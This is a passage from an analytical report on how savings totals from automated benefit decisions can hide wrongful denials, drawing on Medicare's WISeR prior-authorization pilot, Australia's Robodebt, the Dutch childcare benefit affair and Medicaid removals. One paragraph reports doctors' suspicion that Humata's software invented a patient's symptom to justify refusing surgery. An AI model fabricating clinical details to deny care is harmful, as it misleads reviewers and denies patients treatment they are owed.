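3. It takes 25 percent of what is left.
4. It multiplies the result by 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the company's quality score.

CMS has to use an average because nobody submits a bill for a treatment that didn't happen.

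CMS pays a company for a refusal only if it was the company's first decision on the request and nobody later reverses it. CMS settles the payments at least 120 days after each quarter ends. It pays nothing for a refusal if, by then, the company has approved a resubmission that the doctor sent within 120 days of the refusal, or Medicare has paid the claim after an appeal. If an appeal succeeds later, CMS takes the money back. When a company reviews a bill after treatment, CMS applies the same percentages to the amount Medicare would have paid.

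Suppose a treatment has a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 3 percent, and the company has a top quality score. Each qualifying refusal then earns $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $242.50. The company refuses four requests:

| Patient | Did the request meet Medicare's rules? | What happened next | Company's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | The doctor dropped the request | $242.50 |
| B | Yes | The doctor resubmitted within 120 days and got approval | $0 |
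| C | Yes | The doctor treated the patient, billed Medicare and won the appeal | $0 |
| D | Yes | The patient gave up | $242.50 |

The company earns $485, half of it for refusing a treatment that Medicare should have covered. Patients A and D look the same in the payment data because the company refused both requests and nobody overturned either refusal. As in the general savings formula, an uncontested wrongful denial counts as much as a correct one. Recovery audit contractors are also paid a share of the money they recover, but the hospital they challenge has already treated the patient and has a financial reason to contest the decision. Patient D's back was never treated, so there is no bill to dispute.

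The company may keep its fee even if Medicare eventually pays for the treatment. The guide counts a request as a resubmission only if the same doctor or supplier sends it within 120 days. If patient D gets approval after five months, or through another doctor, nothing in the guide appears to cancel the payment for the first refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* states that the company receives only one payment per patient for a given treatment. But the guide treats a request made after 120 days as new, so a second refusal could apparently earn a second payment.

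The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of care that replaces the refused treatment. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a New Jersey doctor describes a patient who needed a back procedure but went to the hospital for more expensive care before approval came. If the company had refused the request and the doctor had dropped it, the company would have earned its usual share even though Medicare had spent more.

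### What the safeguards catch

CMS argues that the rule discourages wrongful refusals, since companies lose their fee when a refusal is reversed and must cover the cost of every resubmission. Whether this is enough depends on how many patients give up. Suppose a resubmission costs the company $50 to review, and every patient who doesn't give up resubmits once and gets approval. The company then earns $242.50 from a wrongful refusal if the patient gives up and loses $50 otherwise. Leaving out the clinician's time on the first review, wrongful refusals are profitable on average if more than about 17 percent of patients give up. In Medicare Advantage, nobody appealed 88.5 percent of denials in 2024, although resubmitting a request is easier than appealing.

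The quality score has little effect on pay. A company with the lowest score still receives 90 percent of the full amount, so it can make up the loss by issuing about 11 percent more qualifying refusals. In the example, a company with 1,000 refusals and the top score would earn $242,500, and one with 1,112 and the lowest score would earn about $242,700.

CMS can also withhold all pay or remove a company from the pilot, which is a much stronger threat to a company that hopes to work until 2031. To use that power well, CMS needs to know which refusals were wrong. It has promised regular audits that compare the companies' decisions with Medicare's coverage rules. Auditors could find patient D's case only if they also sample refusals that nobody contested. Healthcare Dive reported that lawmakers wrote to CMS in June 2026 to ask when it would release the audits.

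The clinician's review should catch mistakes before they reach a patient, but it doesn't always seem to. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and that Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, still refused the surgery, citing numbness. Doctors suspect that the software invents such details. Humata's head said he hadn't heard of that happening. If Webb's account is right, the clinician missed the error, whether a person or the software made it.

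### The government's case

Medicare has good reasons to check these treatments. The health department's inspector general warned in September 2025 that spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700 percent in two years. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites MedPAC's estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unneeded surgery also exposes patients to pain, bleeding and infection. A correct refusal can therefore protect a patient as well as save money, but a savings total also leaves out that protection.

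Paying a company a share of the savings also gives it a reason to invest in finding more waste. Medicare's regular contractors, which CMS pays at cost, review few claims by hand. CMS designed the discount for past denials to exclude savings Medicare would have made anyway, which makes it a more careful baseline than the one CMS used in the first year of its Fraud Prevention System.

CMS also points to earlier prior authorization programs. After it required approval for some outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, Medicare spent $35 million on them in the last six months of 2023, compared with $51 million in the same months of 2019. That drop alone doesn't show whether the patients who went without the procedures needed them.

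The evidence from ambulance rides is better, because researchers looked at patients' health as well as spending. Medicare had begun requiring approval for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency rides, such as trips to dialysis for people with kidney failure, and spending on the rides fell. A 2021 evaluation by Asher, Contreary and colleagues found no adverse effect on emergency service use, hospital stays or deaths, although reviewers had refused some patients' requests. The evaluation included hospital stays for complications of kidney failure, which should have risen if refusals had made people miss dialysis.

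That result supports prior authorization in general more than it supports WISeR, because Medicare's regular contractors handle prior authorization for such services and don't earn a share of what they refuse. The health measures also suit dialysis better than back pain. Someone who misses dialysis can soon end up in the hospital, but someone who goes without a steroid injection may stay at home in pain and never appear in figures on hospital stays or deaths. CMS has said it may also look for signs that the original problem persists, such as more surgery or new painkiller prescriptions, which would come closer to measuring that harm.

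### Letters, refusals and waiting times in 2026

CMS's own letters to the companies are the firmest evidence of delay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained them through a public-records lawsuit. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company and state | Problem CMS raised | Company's reply |
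|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters had gone to providers or patients | Had joined about a month late; said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denial | None released |
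| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension | None released |

CMS noticed the problems within weeks and, in Innovaccer's case, threatened to withhold payment. But the letters do not show how individual patients fared. Someone among the 459 may have waited three weeks for a decision, but the letters do not show whether the treatment was approved or needed.

The lawsuit also produced status reports with some figures on refusals. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. One request in the reports had gone unanswered for 83 days. Virtix's refusal rate justifies a closer look, but the rate alone doesn't show that the company was wrong, because doctors may have sent many requests that broke the rules or lacked paperwork, and the totals may count several refusals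 of the same request.

The figures from other states are also hard to interpret. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every Ohio request automatically until it had finished its software. A high approval rate in Ohio's first months would not be evidence of the quality of the requests. One provider who filled in a feedback form about Innovaccer in March reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes with a decision. If Innovaccer was still approving everything then, patients were waiting even though nobody was reviewing their requests.

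The head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases in which the clinical data support approval. This implies that 12 percent of the requests Humata itself considers valid don't get an immediate yes. The 88 percent is not an approval rate, because it leaves out requests the company considers unsupported.

A fair comparison would need the number of first requests, refusals, resubmissions and reversals in all six states, counted the same way. CMS planned to collect such figures from the companies. The comparison became harder in July 2026, when companies began exempting doctors who had sent at least 10 requests and had at least 90 percent of them approved. This spares those doctors paperwork but removes their requests from the count, so a company's refusal rate could rise even if it judges requests the same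 way as before.

The most detailed account of waiting times comes from Washington State. In April, the state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Hanson reports that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Healthcare Dive reports that the University of Washington's medical system waited 15 to 20 days on average for a response and had nearly 100 patients waiting for epidural injections. The hospitals also complained that refusals often contradicted the clinical rules. CMS replied that it had no evidence of inappropriate denials and that requests could take longer if they went through one of its regular contractors.

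The survey covers only a few hospitals, all in one state, and they have a financial interest in the outcome. Its findings are still consistent with what CMS had written to Virtix in March about incomplete letters. The survey is better evidence of delay than of wrongful refusal, because the hospitals were judging refusals of their own requests.

Neprash and Barnett published the first study with a comparison group in JAMA in October. The study, summarized in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), used electronic health records to compare how often patients received the treatments in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. In the pilot states, epidural injections were 15 percent below the level that trends elsewhere predicted, and the other targeted treatments were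 nearly 20 percent below. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that treatments outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The records also include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the drop among those subject to the new rules was probably larger.

Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Doctors may have learned how to get approval, or some injections may have been postponed from the first quarter to the second, in which case part of the early saving was only delayed spending.

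The drop also includes treatments that no company refused. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets epidural injections every quarter, told KFF Health News that he had skipped an extra visit his clinic wanted, a five-hour round trip to fill out a form. He is considering getting future injections in Kansas, which is outside the pilot. If his doctor never sends a request, Medicare still spends less, but no company earns a fee. The companies' pay therefore doesn't reflect all averted spending, and a count of refusals would leave out some patients who went without treatment.

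### What data would settle whether refusals were right

CMS could estimate how many denials were wrong by drawing a random sample from each company, including denials that nobody contested. Independent clinicians would review the full medical records without knowing what the company had decided. The sample would also include some approved requests, to show how often the companies let improper ones through. The inspector general's 2022 review of Medicare Advantage denials used 247 files to estimate the wrongful share to within a range of about 10 percentage points, so about 1,500 files in total could give similar precision for each of the six companies.

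CMS could also trace what happened to patients after a refusal. Traditional Medicare pays doctors directly, so its claims should show whether a patient later got the treatment, from another doctor or in another state, or had surgery instead. Combined with the file review, the claims would distinguish patients like D from patients like A. They would also show how long people with valid requests waited. CMS should measure that wait up to the day of treatment, not only up to the company's decision.

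Pain is harder to trace through claims, so someone would have to ask patients about it. CMS has planned a questionnaire for doctors and patients, but its listed topics concern the process, such as how easy it was to submit a request and whether the reasons for a decision were clear. Asking both refused and approved patients a few questions about pain and daily activities would provide information missing from the claims.

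### The pilot in Congress

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026) concluded that the health department should have sent Congress the notice that set up the pilot before the notice took effect. The department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO found that it substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients because a new way of reviewing claims could change which ones Medicare pays, even though Medicare's coverage rules stayed the same.

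Opposition to the pilot has come from both parties. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. But on July 16, the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to end the pilot by Senator Ron Wyden, one of four Democrats who had asked for GAO's decision (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

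CMS's innovation chief, Abe Sutton, told KFF Health News that the agency was not currently considering changes to the list of treatments. A June 2025 planning document, which EFF obtained, had raised the possibility of adding more urgent services, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. Waiting several weeks would be far more dangerous for some patients who need those services than for most who need the treatments now on the list.

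The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so opponents could try to attach the ban to the next spending bill.

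## Public inquiries: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit affair

A savings total can be wrong because nobody checked the decisions behind it, or because officials found the errors and carried on. Audits and appeal records seldom show which happened. A public inquiry often can, since it can make witnesses testify and agencies hand over their emails. Australia held a royal commission from August 2022 to July 2023 into Robodebt, its scheme for claiming welfare debts based on averaged income. In 2020, a committee of the Dutch parliament questioned ministers and officials about a similar failure in childcare benefits.

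### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but an employer's report to the tax office gives one total for a year or part of a year. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government spread this total evenly over a period and compared the result with the income people had reported, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the final settlement with Robodebt's victims.

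Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work (all sums are in Australian dollars). She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits for them. Under simplified, invented rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
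| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $75 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to $5,525, and a 10 percent penalty raises the demand to $6,077.50. She owes nothing.

The error comes from averaging over the wrong period. If her employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, averaging over those 13 fortnights would have given the correct figure of $2,000 a fortnight. Officials often used the dates the employer supplied, which might not match the weeks worked. Michigan's MiDAS made the same error with quarterly wages.

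Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned $260 every other fortnight and declared none of it would owe $55 for each of 13 fortnights, or $715. Their average income of $130 a fortnight is below the $150 limit, so averaging would produce no debt.

Officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that it reflected their earnings. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner accepted that use as legitimate. Averaging works for a person with a steady wage, and the recipient could confirm that theirs had been steady.

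### Who had to prove the debt

Before the scheme, compliance officers talked to recipients, examined their files and could require employers to supply information. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how, under the scheme, the department instead sent people an income figure and told them to go online and explain any difference. If they didn't answer, or accepted the figure, the system averaged it and raised a debt. The department could add a penalty automatically, although the law required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income.

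Some people had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had warned them at the time to keep payslips. As in the earlier example of two offices, moving the burden of proof to claimants raises reported savings even if the number of real overpayments stays the same.

The government then took money from current benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that Centrelink, the benefits office, took $11,500 from her account in 2017 without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the loss left her unable to pay for her daughter's medical care.

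### The savings forecast

The 2015 budget included a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, planned to apply the scheme to 866,857 cases in which tax and benefit records disagreed, drawn from three financial years.

The royal commission found two faults in this reasoning. First, a disagreement between records doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment. Second, staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years, and had probably found most of the overpayments. The planners seem to have assumed the unchecked files held similar sums.

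The forecast grew anyway as the government extended the scheme to later years. The mid-year budget estimate in 2016 was $3.7 billion and later rose to $4 billion over four years, according to The Canberra Times' *The federal government's credibility gap on the robo debt fiasco just got worse*.

Officials had warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. That figure doesn't show the size or direction of the differences, so a debt that was wrong by $5 counts the same as one that should not have existed. But Human Services had the manual calculations and could have measured the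 size of the errors before sending any letters.

In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then social services minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that reached the cabinet's budget committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The royal commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who then headed Human Services, knew this was misleading and stayed silent. It said she knew that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the promised savings depended on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

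The department ran a pilot on 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than the budget planners had assumed. The royal commission reasoned that, at full scale, about 60 percent of cases would end in debts based on averaged income, which were probably inaccurate. The lack of replies should have made officials less confident in the debts, but it made the debts easier to raise, because anyone who didn't reply got one by default.

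Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for Campbell. An email in November 2015 recorded that the briefing would not go to her, and the royal commission could not establish whether she had heard the results some other way. Managers meanwhile measured success by completed reviews and savings, and their reports to the minister in 2016 left out the staff's concerns.

In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaged income was not enough evidence for a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. It hired the consulting firm PwC, whose nearly finished report described the scheme's deficiencies. The royal commission found that Campbell decided against having the report delivered. The department kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019, about two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on the practice.

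### What the reported savings consisted of

The Parliament of Australia's *Centrelink's compliance program* gives the department's results up to June 2019, taken from a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. Australian budget figures are reported either as fiscal savings, which use accrual accounting and count a debt when an agency raises it, or as underlying cash, which counts money when it is paid or received.

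| Financial year | Fiscal savings | Underlying cash | Department's costs | Completed reviews | Reviews that led to a debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | $401.2m | $55.8m | $71.8m | 101,563 | 98% |
| 2016–17 | $324.5m | $148.8m | $110.4m | 214,842 | 74% |
| 2017–18 | $405.0m | $175.4m | $192.8m | 220,401 | 75% |
| 2018–19 | $804.6m | $333.5m | $231.0m | 418,835 | 84% |
| Total | $1,935.3m | $713.5m | $606.0m | 955,641 | 81% |

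The measures saved about $3.20 in fiscal terms for every dollar spent but returned about $1.18 in cash, and in two of the four years they brought in less cash than they cost. The department nevertheless projected another $2.1 billion in fiscal savings over the next three years.

The original costing assumed that people would do nearly everything online. When they didn't, the department had to hire contract and agency staff to answer questions. In InnovationAus' *Audit puts heat on DHS digital shift*, the department acknowledges that it later had to revise both the costs and the savings.

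The last column of the table shows that four in five reviews led to a debt, but this is not an accuracy rate, because it includes debts raised when the person never replied. In the three financial years from 2017–18, staff or software used averaging in about 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations, so at most about half of the debts rested entirely on evidence of what people earned each fortnight.

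About 80 percent of the Robodebt letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. The press called the rest a "20 per cent error rate", which the department denied. If the department was right to clear those people, more than 20 percent of the letters went to people who owed nothing, because the other 80 percent included people who owed nothing but couldn't prove it.

Auditors also concentrated on the money. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of Selected Fraud Prevention and Compliance Budget Measures* covered seven welfare measures introduced between 2012–13 and 2015–16. Its three main criteria concerned design, monitoring, and whether the measures had achieved the expected savings and other benefits. None directly covered whether the debts were correct. Government News' *Human Services fraud and compliance blitz draws fire from Audit Office* reports that the auditors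 judged two of the seven effective and found that four had missed their savings targets.

The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, disputed the accounting. He told SBS that all fraud and compliance work together had saved $1.44 billion, against a target of $1.07 billion.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Human Services' Compliance Strategies* later found that the department's strategy for 2015–16 to 2017–18 was well informed and based on yearly risk reviews. Robodebt ran through all three years. An agency can plan its work carefully, as this one apparently did, and still use an unlawful calculation to carry it out.

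### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. According to Beach, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded $746 million, more than all the cash it had reported saving by June 2019.

At the press conference on the royal commission's report, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out its final accounts for Robodebt, which appear in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme cost an estimated $971.4 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved an estimated $406.2 million. The government therefore lost $565.2 million on a measure it had once expected to save billions. The royal commission did not try to estimate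 the wider cost to the economy and society.

That loss has since grown. A 2021 class action settlement gave victims about $112 million. Two of them sought to appeal after the royal commission uncovered thousands of documents their lawyers had not seen, and the government agreed to a new settlement in 2025. Beach approved it on June 23, 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier sum, including $475 million in compensation. If it pays the full amount, the net cost will be about $1.1 billion.

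Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement. After a $35 million commission for the company that funded the lawsuit, the average payment would be roughly $3,500. Many will get a fixed $1,750 or $1,000, while others can claim for specific losses, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

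The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if the debt contributed to the death. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme. The commission was confident there had been other such deaths but could not establish how many.

The refunds don't show how many recipients had claimed their benefits correctly. The settlement includes a category for people who, when officials recalculated their debt without averaging, owed at least as much as had already been taken from them. The government had no lawful basis for their original debts, but they did owe money. It cancelled all the averaged debts instead of recalculating each one, so nobody can say what share of them was entirely false. Michigan's review of its fraud findings came closer to answering that question, although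 it too left many cases unresolved.

### Findings about officials

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which examines corruption in the federal government. In March 2026, the NACC announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). The NACC found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had in 2017 misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

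Neither faces criminal charges. Key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial, and the anti-corruption commission judged the remaining evidence insufficient.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018. The royal commission had found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled, and it had rejected part of his evidence as untrue. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claims that the new investigation rejected both conclusions. He is an interested party, but the anti-corruption commission did attribute his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

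The two bodies applied different tests, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt. Their disagreement also shows that inquiries are weakest at determining what people were thinking. Emails can establish that averaging disappeared from a proposal between drafts, but what each reader understood or intended is partly a matter of judgment.

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards their childcare bill and settles the amount later. Parents have to pay the rest of the bill themselves. After a 2013 scandal over benefits claimed by Bulgarian gangs, politicians demanded tougher controls, and the authority set up a team to pursue fraud involving childcare agencies and other intermediaries. The business case for extra fraud staff required them to recover at least as much money as they cost, which gave them much the same incentive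 as Medicare's recovery audit contractors.

The authority applied the law in a way that made each recovery large. For example, a family's childcare might cost €12,000 a year, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the parents responsible for the other €2,000. If the parents could document payments of only €1,500, a proportional reduction would mean asking for about €417 back. The authority could instead demand the whole €10,000, because the parents had not shown that they had paid their full share. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

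Even when a flagged claim had a real shortfall, most of the money recovered could therefore be money the family should have kept. In this example, the recovery is 24 times the overpayment. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, so a missing receipt could leave a family with a debt it had no practical way to repay.

From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model that scored benefit applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International reported that the staff who checked the applications did not know why the model had given an application a high score.

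The model helped select families for scrutiny, but it did not determine how much the authority told them to repay. Some of the worst-treated parents came to the authority's attention because investigators suspected their childcare agency. Even if the model had not used nationality, parents with incomplete records could still have faced demands for full repayment.

The parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands have qualified. It had set aside about €500 million for compensation earlier in 2020, but by 2022 the expected cost, including administration, had passed €5 billion, and it has risen since.

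### How far the findings carry

Robodebt had reported savings of hundreds of millions of dollars every year for four years while it raised unlawful debts. This one well-documented failure, whether or not it was typical, is enough to disprove the claim that a savings total shows a system works.

However, two failures cannot show how often programs harm honest claimants. If a country ran 200 programs that flag claims and inquiries examined two disasters, their findings would be the same whether 20 or 150 of the programs were harming honest claimants. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that outcomes are missing for whole programs rather than for individual cases.

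Factors other than harm also affect which programs are investigated. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people and led to a class action, and a royal commission followed after the opposition promised one and won an election. A program that wrongly took $200 from each of 3,000 people would probably never face an inquiry, even if its error rate were higher than Robodebt's.

The effect of a savings target is even harder to isolate. Both governments had one, but so did the other Australian welfare measures that auditors examined. Testing whether targets make wrongful debts more common would require comparing programs with and without them. Inquiries partly make up for the lack of such a comparison with internal documents from a single case. The royal commission's evidence that officials dropped averaging from a proposal while under pressure to deliver savings reveals more about motive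 than a comparison of error rates would.

Hindsight makes those documents look clearer than they were. A commissioner who knows a scheme was unlawful will naturally pick out the lawyers who doubted it. Most large programs probably have internal objections on file, and few people go back to the objections that turned out to be mistaken.

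## Court findings, renewal data and surveys: people removed from Medicaid

Medicaid allows a wider comparison than public inquiries into a few programs that failed badly, because every state has to recheck its enrollees, usually once a year. Since 2023, states have had to tell CMS how many people they removed and how many of those removals were for missing paperwork. A savings total from these rechecks can include money saved by removing people the state never found ineligible, so it has the same weakness as a total from a fraud model.

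### How a renewal works

GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025) describes how states renew coverage. The state first checks data it already holds, such as income records from its food assistance program. If those data show that the person still qualifies, the state must renew coverage without asking them for anything, which officials call an ex parte renewal. Otherwise the state sends a form and may ask for documents such as payslips. It ends coverage for people whose answers show that they no longer qualify and for people who don't answer in time. Removal of the second group is called procedural disenrollment, because they lose coverage over missing paperwork or a missed deadline and nobody has found them ineligible.

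Software does most of this in Tennessee. Before the pandemic, the state's program, TennCare, handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month, plus 200,000 extra checks after events such as a birthday or a change of income. Its system, TEDS, applies a long list of rules and can approve or end coverage without anyone reviewing the case. It also assembles the letter explaining the decision, using if-then statements to choose the wording.

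### Why a removal lowers spending

Most people on Medicaid are in private plans, and the state pays these plans a fixed monthly fee per member. When the state removes someone, the fee stops. Suppose the fee is $500 and a state removes 1,000 people, 400 who no longer qualify and 600 who still do. A third of those 600 re-enroll after four months.

| | People | Months without coverage in the first year | Spending avoided |
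|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 400 | 12 | $2.4m |
| Eligible, back after four months | 200 | 4 | $0.4m |
| Eligible, still out after a year | 400 | 12 | $2.4m |
| Total | 1,000 | | $5.2m |

The budget shows $5.2 million less spending, $2.8 million of which comes from removing people who were entitled to coverage. In the earlier savings formula, a wrongful denial no longer counted as savings after a successful appeal. Here the state still saves four months of fees for each person who returns, unless it restores coverage retroactively.

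The monthly fee is also why states need to check eligibility. If a state doesn't notice that someone has moved away, it keeps paying a plan for a member who no longer uses it.

### The Tennessee ruling

In August 2024, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) traces much of the trouble to TEDS, a system built by the consulting firm Deloitte that replaced two older systems in 2019.

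Tennessee has dozens of Medicaid eligibility categories. Some disabled people who lose Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit, can stay on Medicaid through categories that ignore part of their other income. For several months after TEDS, TennCare's eligibility software, launched, it didn't consistently load the markers for those categories. Michael Hill qualified through one for adults whose disability began before age 22. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS, the software put him in a category that ignores less income, found him over the limit and started to end his coverage.

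TEDS also sometimes put people in the wrong household. It merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address, got no reply and ended coverage for her and her five children. She found out when she phoned three days later, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way of knowing which people were in the wrong household and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

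Staff also made mistakes. In 2023 a TennCare employee looked for Patrick Guyton's disability marker only in the usual place on the screen and didn't find it. TennCare then mistakenly warned him that his coverage would end.

The court's findings about appeals give reason to distrust any accuracy figure based on TennCare's appeal records. The court found it misleading for the letters to say TennCare had considered people for other kinds of coverage. The letters also didn't mention the 90 days in which a person can send missing papers and have the case reconsidered. TennCare refused hearings to people who hadn't raised what it considered a valid factual dispute, and refused exceptions to people who said its letter had never arrived.

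The plaintiffs won only in part, because they failed to prove that the state had no system for accommodating disabled people or that it gave them too little in-person help. Judge Crenshaw praised the diligence of many TennCare staff. TennCare regarded TEDS as a vast improvement on the two old systems, neither of which could decide a case automatically. In 2020 it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that someone had lost the cash benefit before acting on the loss.

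According to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*, the state unlawfully ended coverage for thousands of families. The size of the class that sued doesn't give a more precise count of them, because the class includes nearly everyone who has lost TennCare since March 2019, rightly or wrongly.

The ruling established liability but ordered no remedy. Crenshaw sent the parties to mediation. A hearing on relief would follow if the talks failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a case page by lawyers for the plaintiffs. In September 2024, Crenshaw (2024) clarified that the ruling was not a final judgment, so the time to appeal had not started. By then, more than five years after TEDS launched, the court had not ordered TennCare to change anything.

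### One fault in 30 states

A court examined TennCare's errors only after 35 people sued. Federal officials found a more widespread fault in 2023, when states resumed removing people after a long pause. During the pandemic, Congress had given states extra money to keep almost everyone enrolled, and enrollment in Medicaid and the related children's program grew from 71 million to 94 million. From April 2023, states had to check everyone's eligibility again, a process known as the unwinding.

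Children can usually qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than adults. Suppose a mother gets a raise, and state data show that her son still qualifies but the state needs more information about her. The state should renew the son's coverage and send a form about the mother. Many states' systems instead sent a form for the whole household and, if it didn't come back, removed both. In a letter, CMS (2023) reminded states that they must renew each person for whom they have enough information, whatever happens to the rest of the household.

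Thirty jurisdictions told CMS that they had the fault, and CBS News reported that these were 29 states and the District of Columbia. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported that nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage. Maryland restored coverage retroactively for 5,153 children, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023).

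This is the most reliable national count of wrongful removals, because states already had data indicating that these people qualified. It equals about 2 percent of everyone removed during the unwinding. The count is a minimum because it covers only one programming error and leaves out people whose eligibility the state could not confirm from its own data.

### Removals without a finding

GAO reports that states completed 89 million eligibility checks from March 2023 to September 2024 and removed 26.8 million people. Nearly 19 million of the removals, about 70 percent, were procedural. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* notes that nobody knows how many of those people still qualified, because the states never determined whether they did. Assuming every finding of ineligibility was correct, the wrongful share of removals could be anywhere from 2 percent to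 about 70 percent. The low figure counts only the removals caused by the household fault, and the high figure counts every procedural removal.

Some of the people who didn't reply had probably moved, found a job with insurance or guessed that they no longer qualified. Others never had a fair chance to reply. ABC 17 News' *20 million people lost their Medicaid coverage in the last year* lists forms sent to old addresses and forms that people couldn't understand. Before the unwinding, the federal government estimated that 40 percent of the White non-Latino people and 52 percent of the Latino people whom states removed would still be eligible. These forecasts fall well inside the range.

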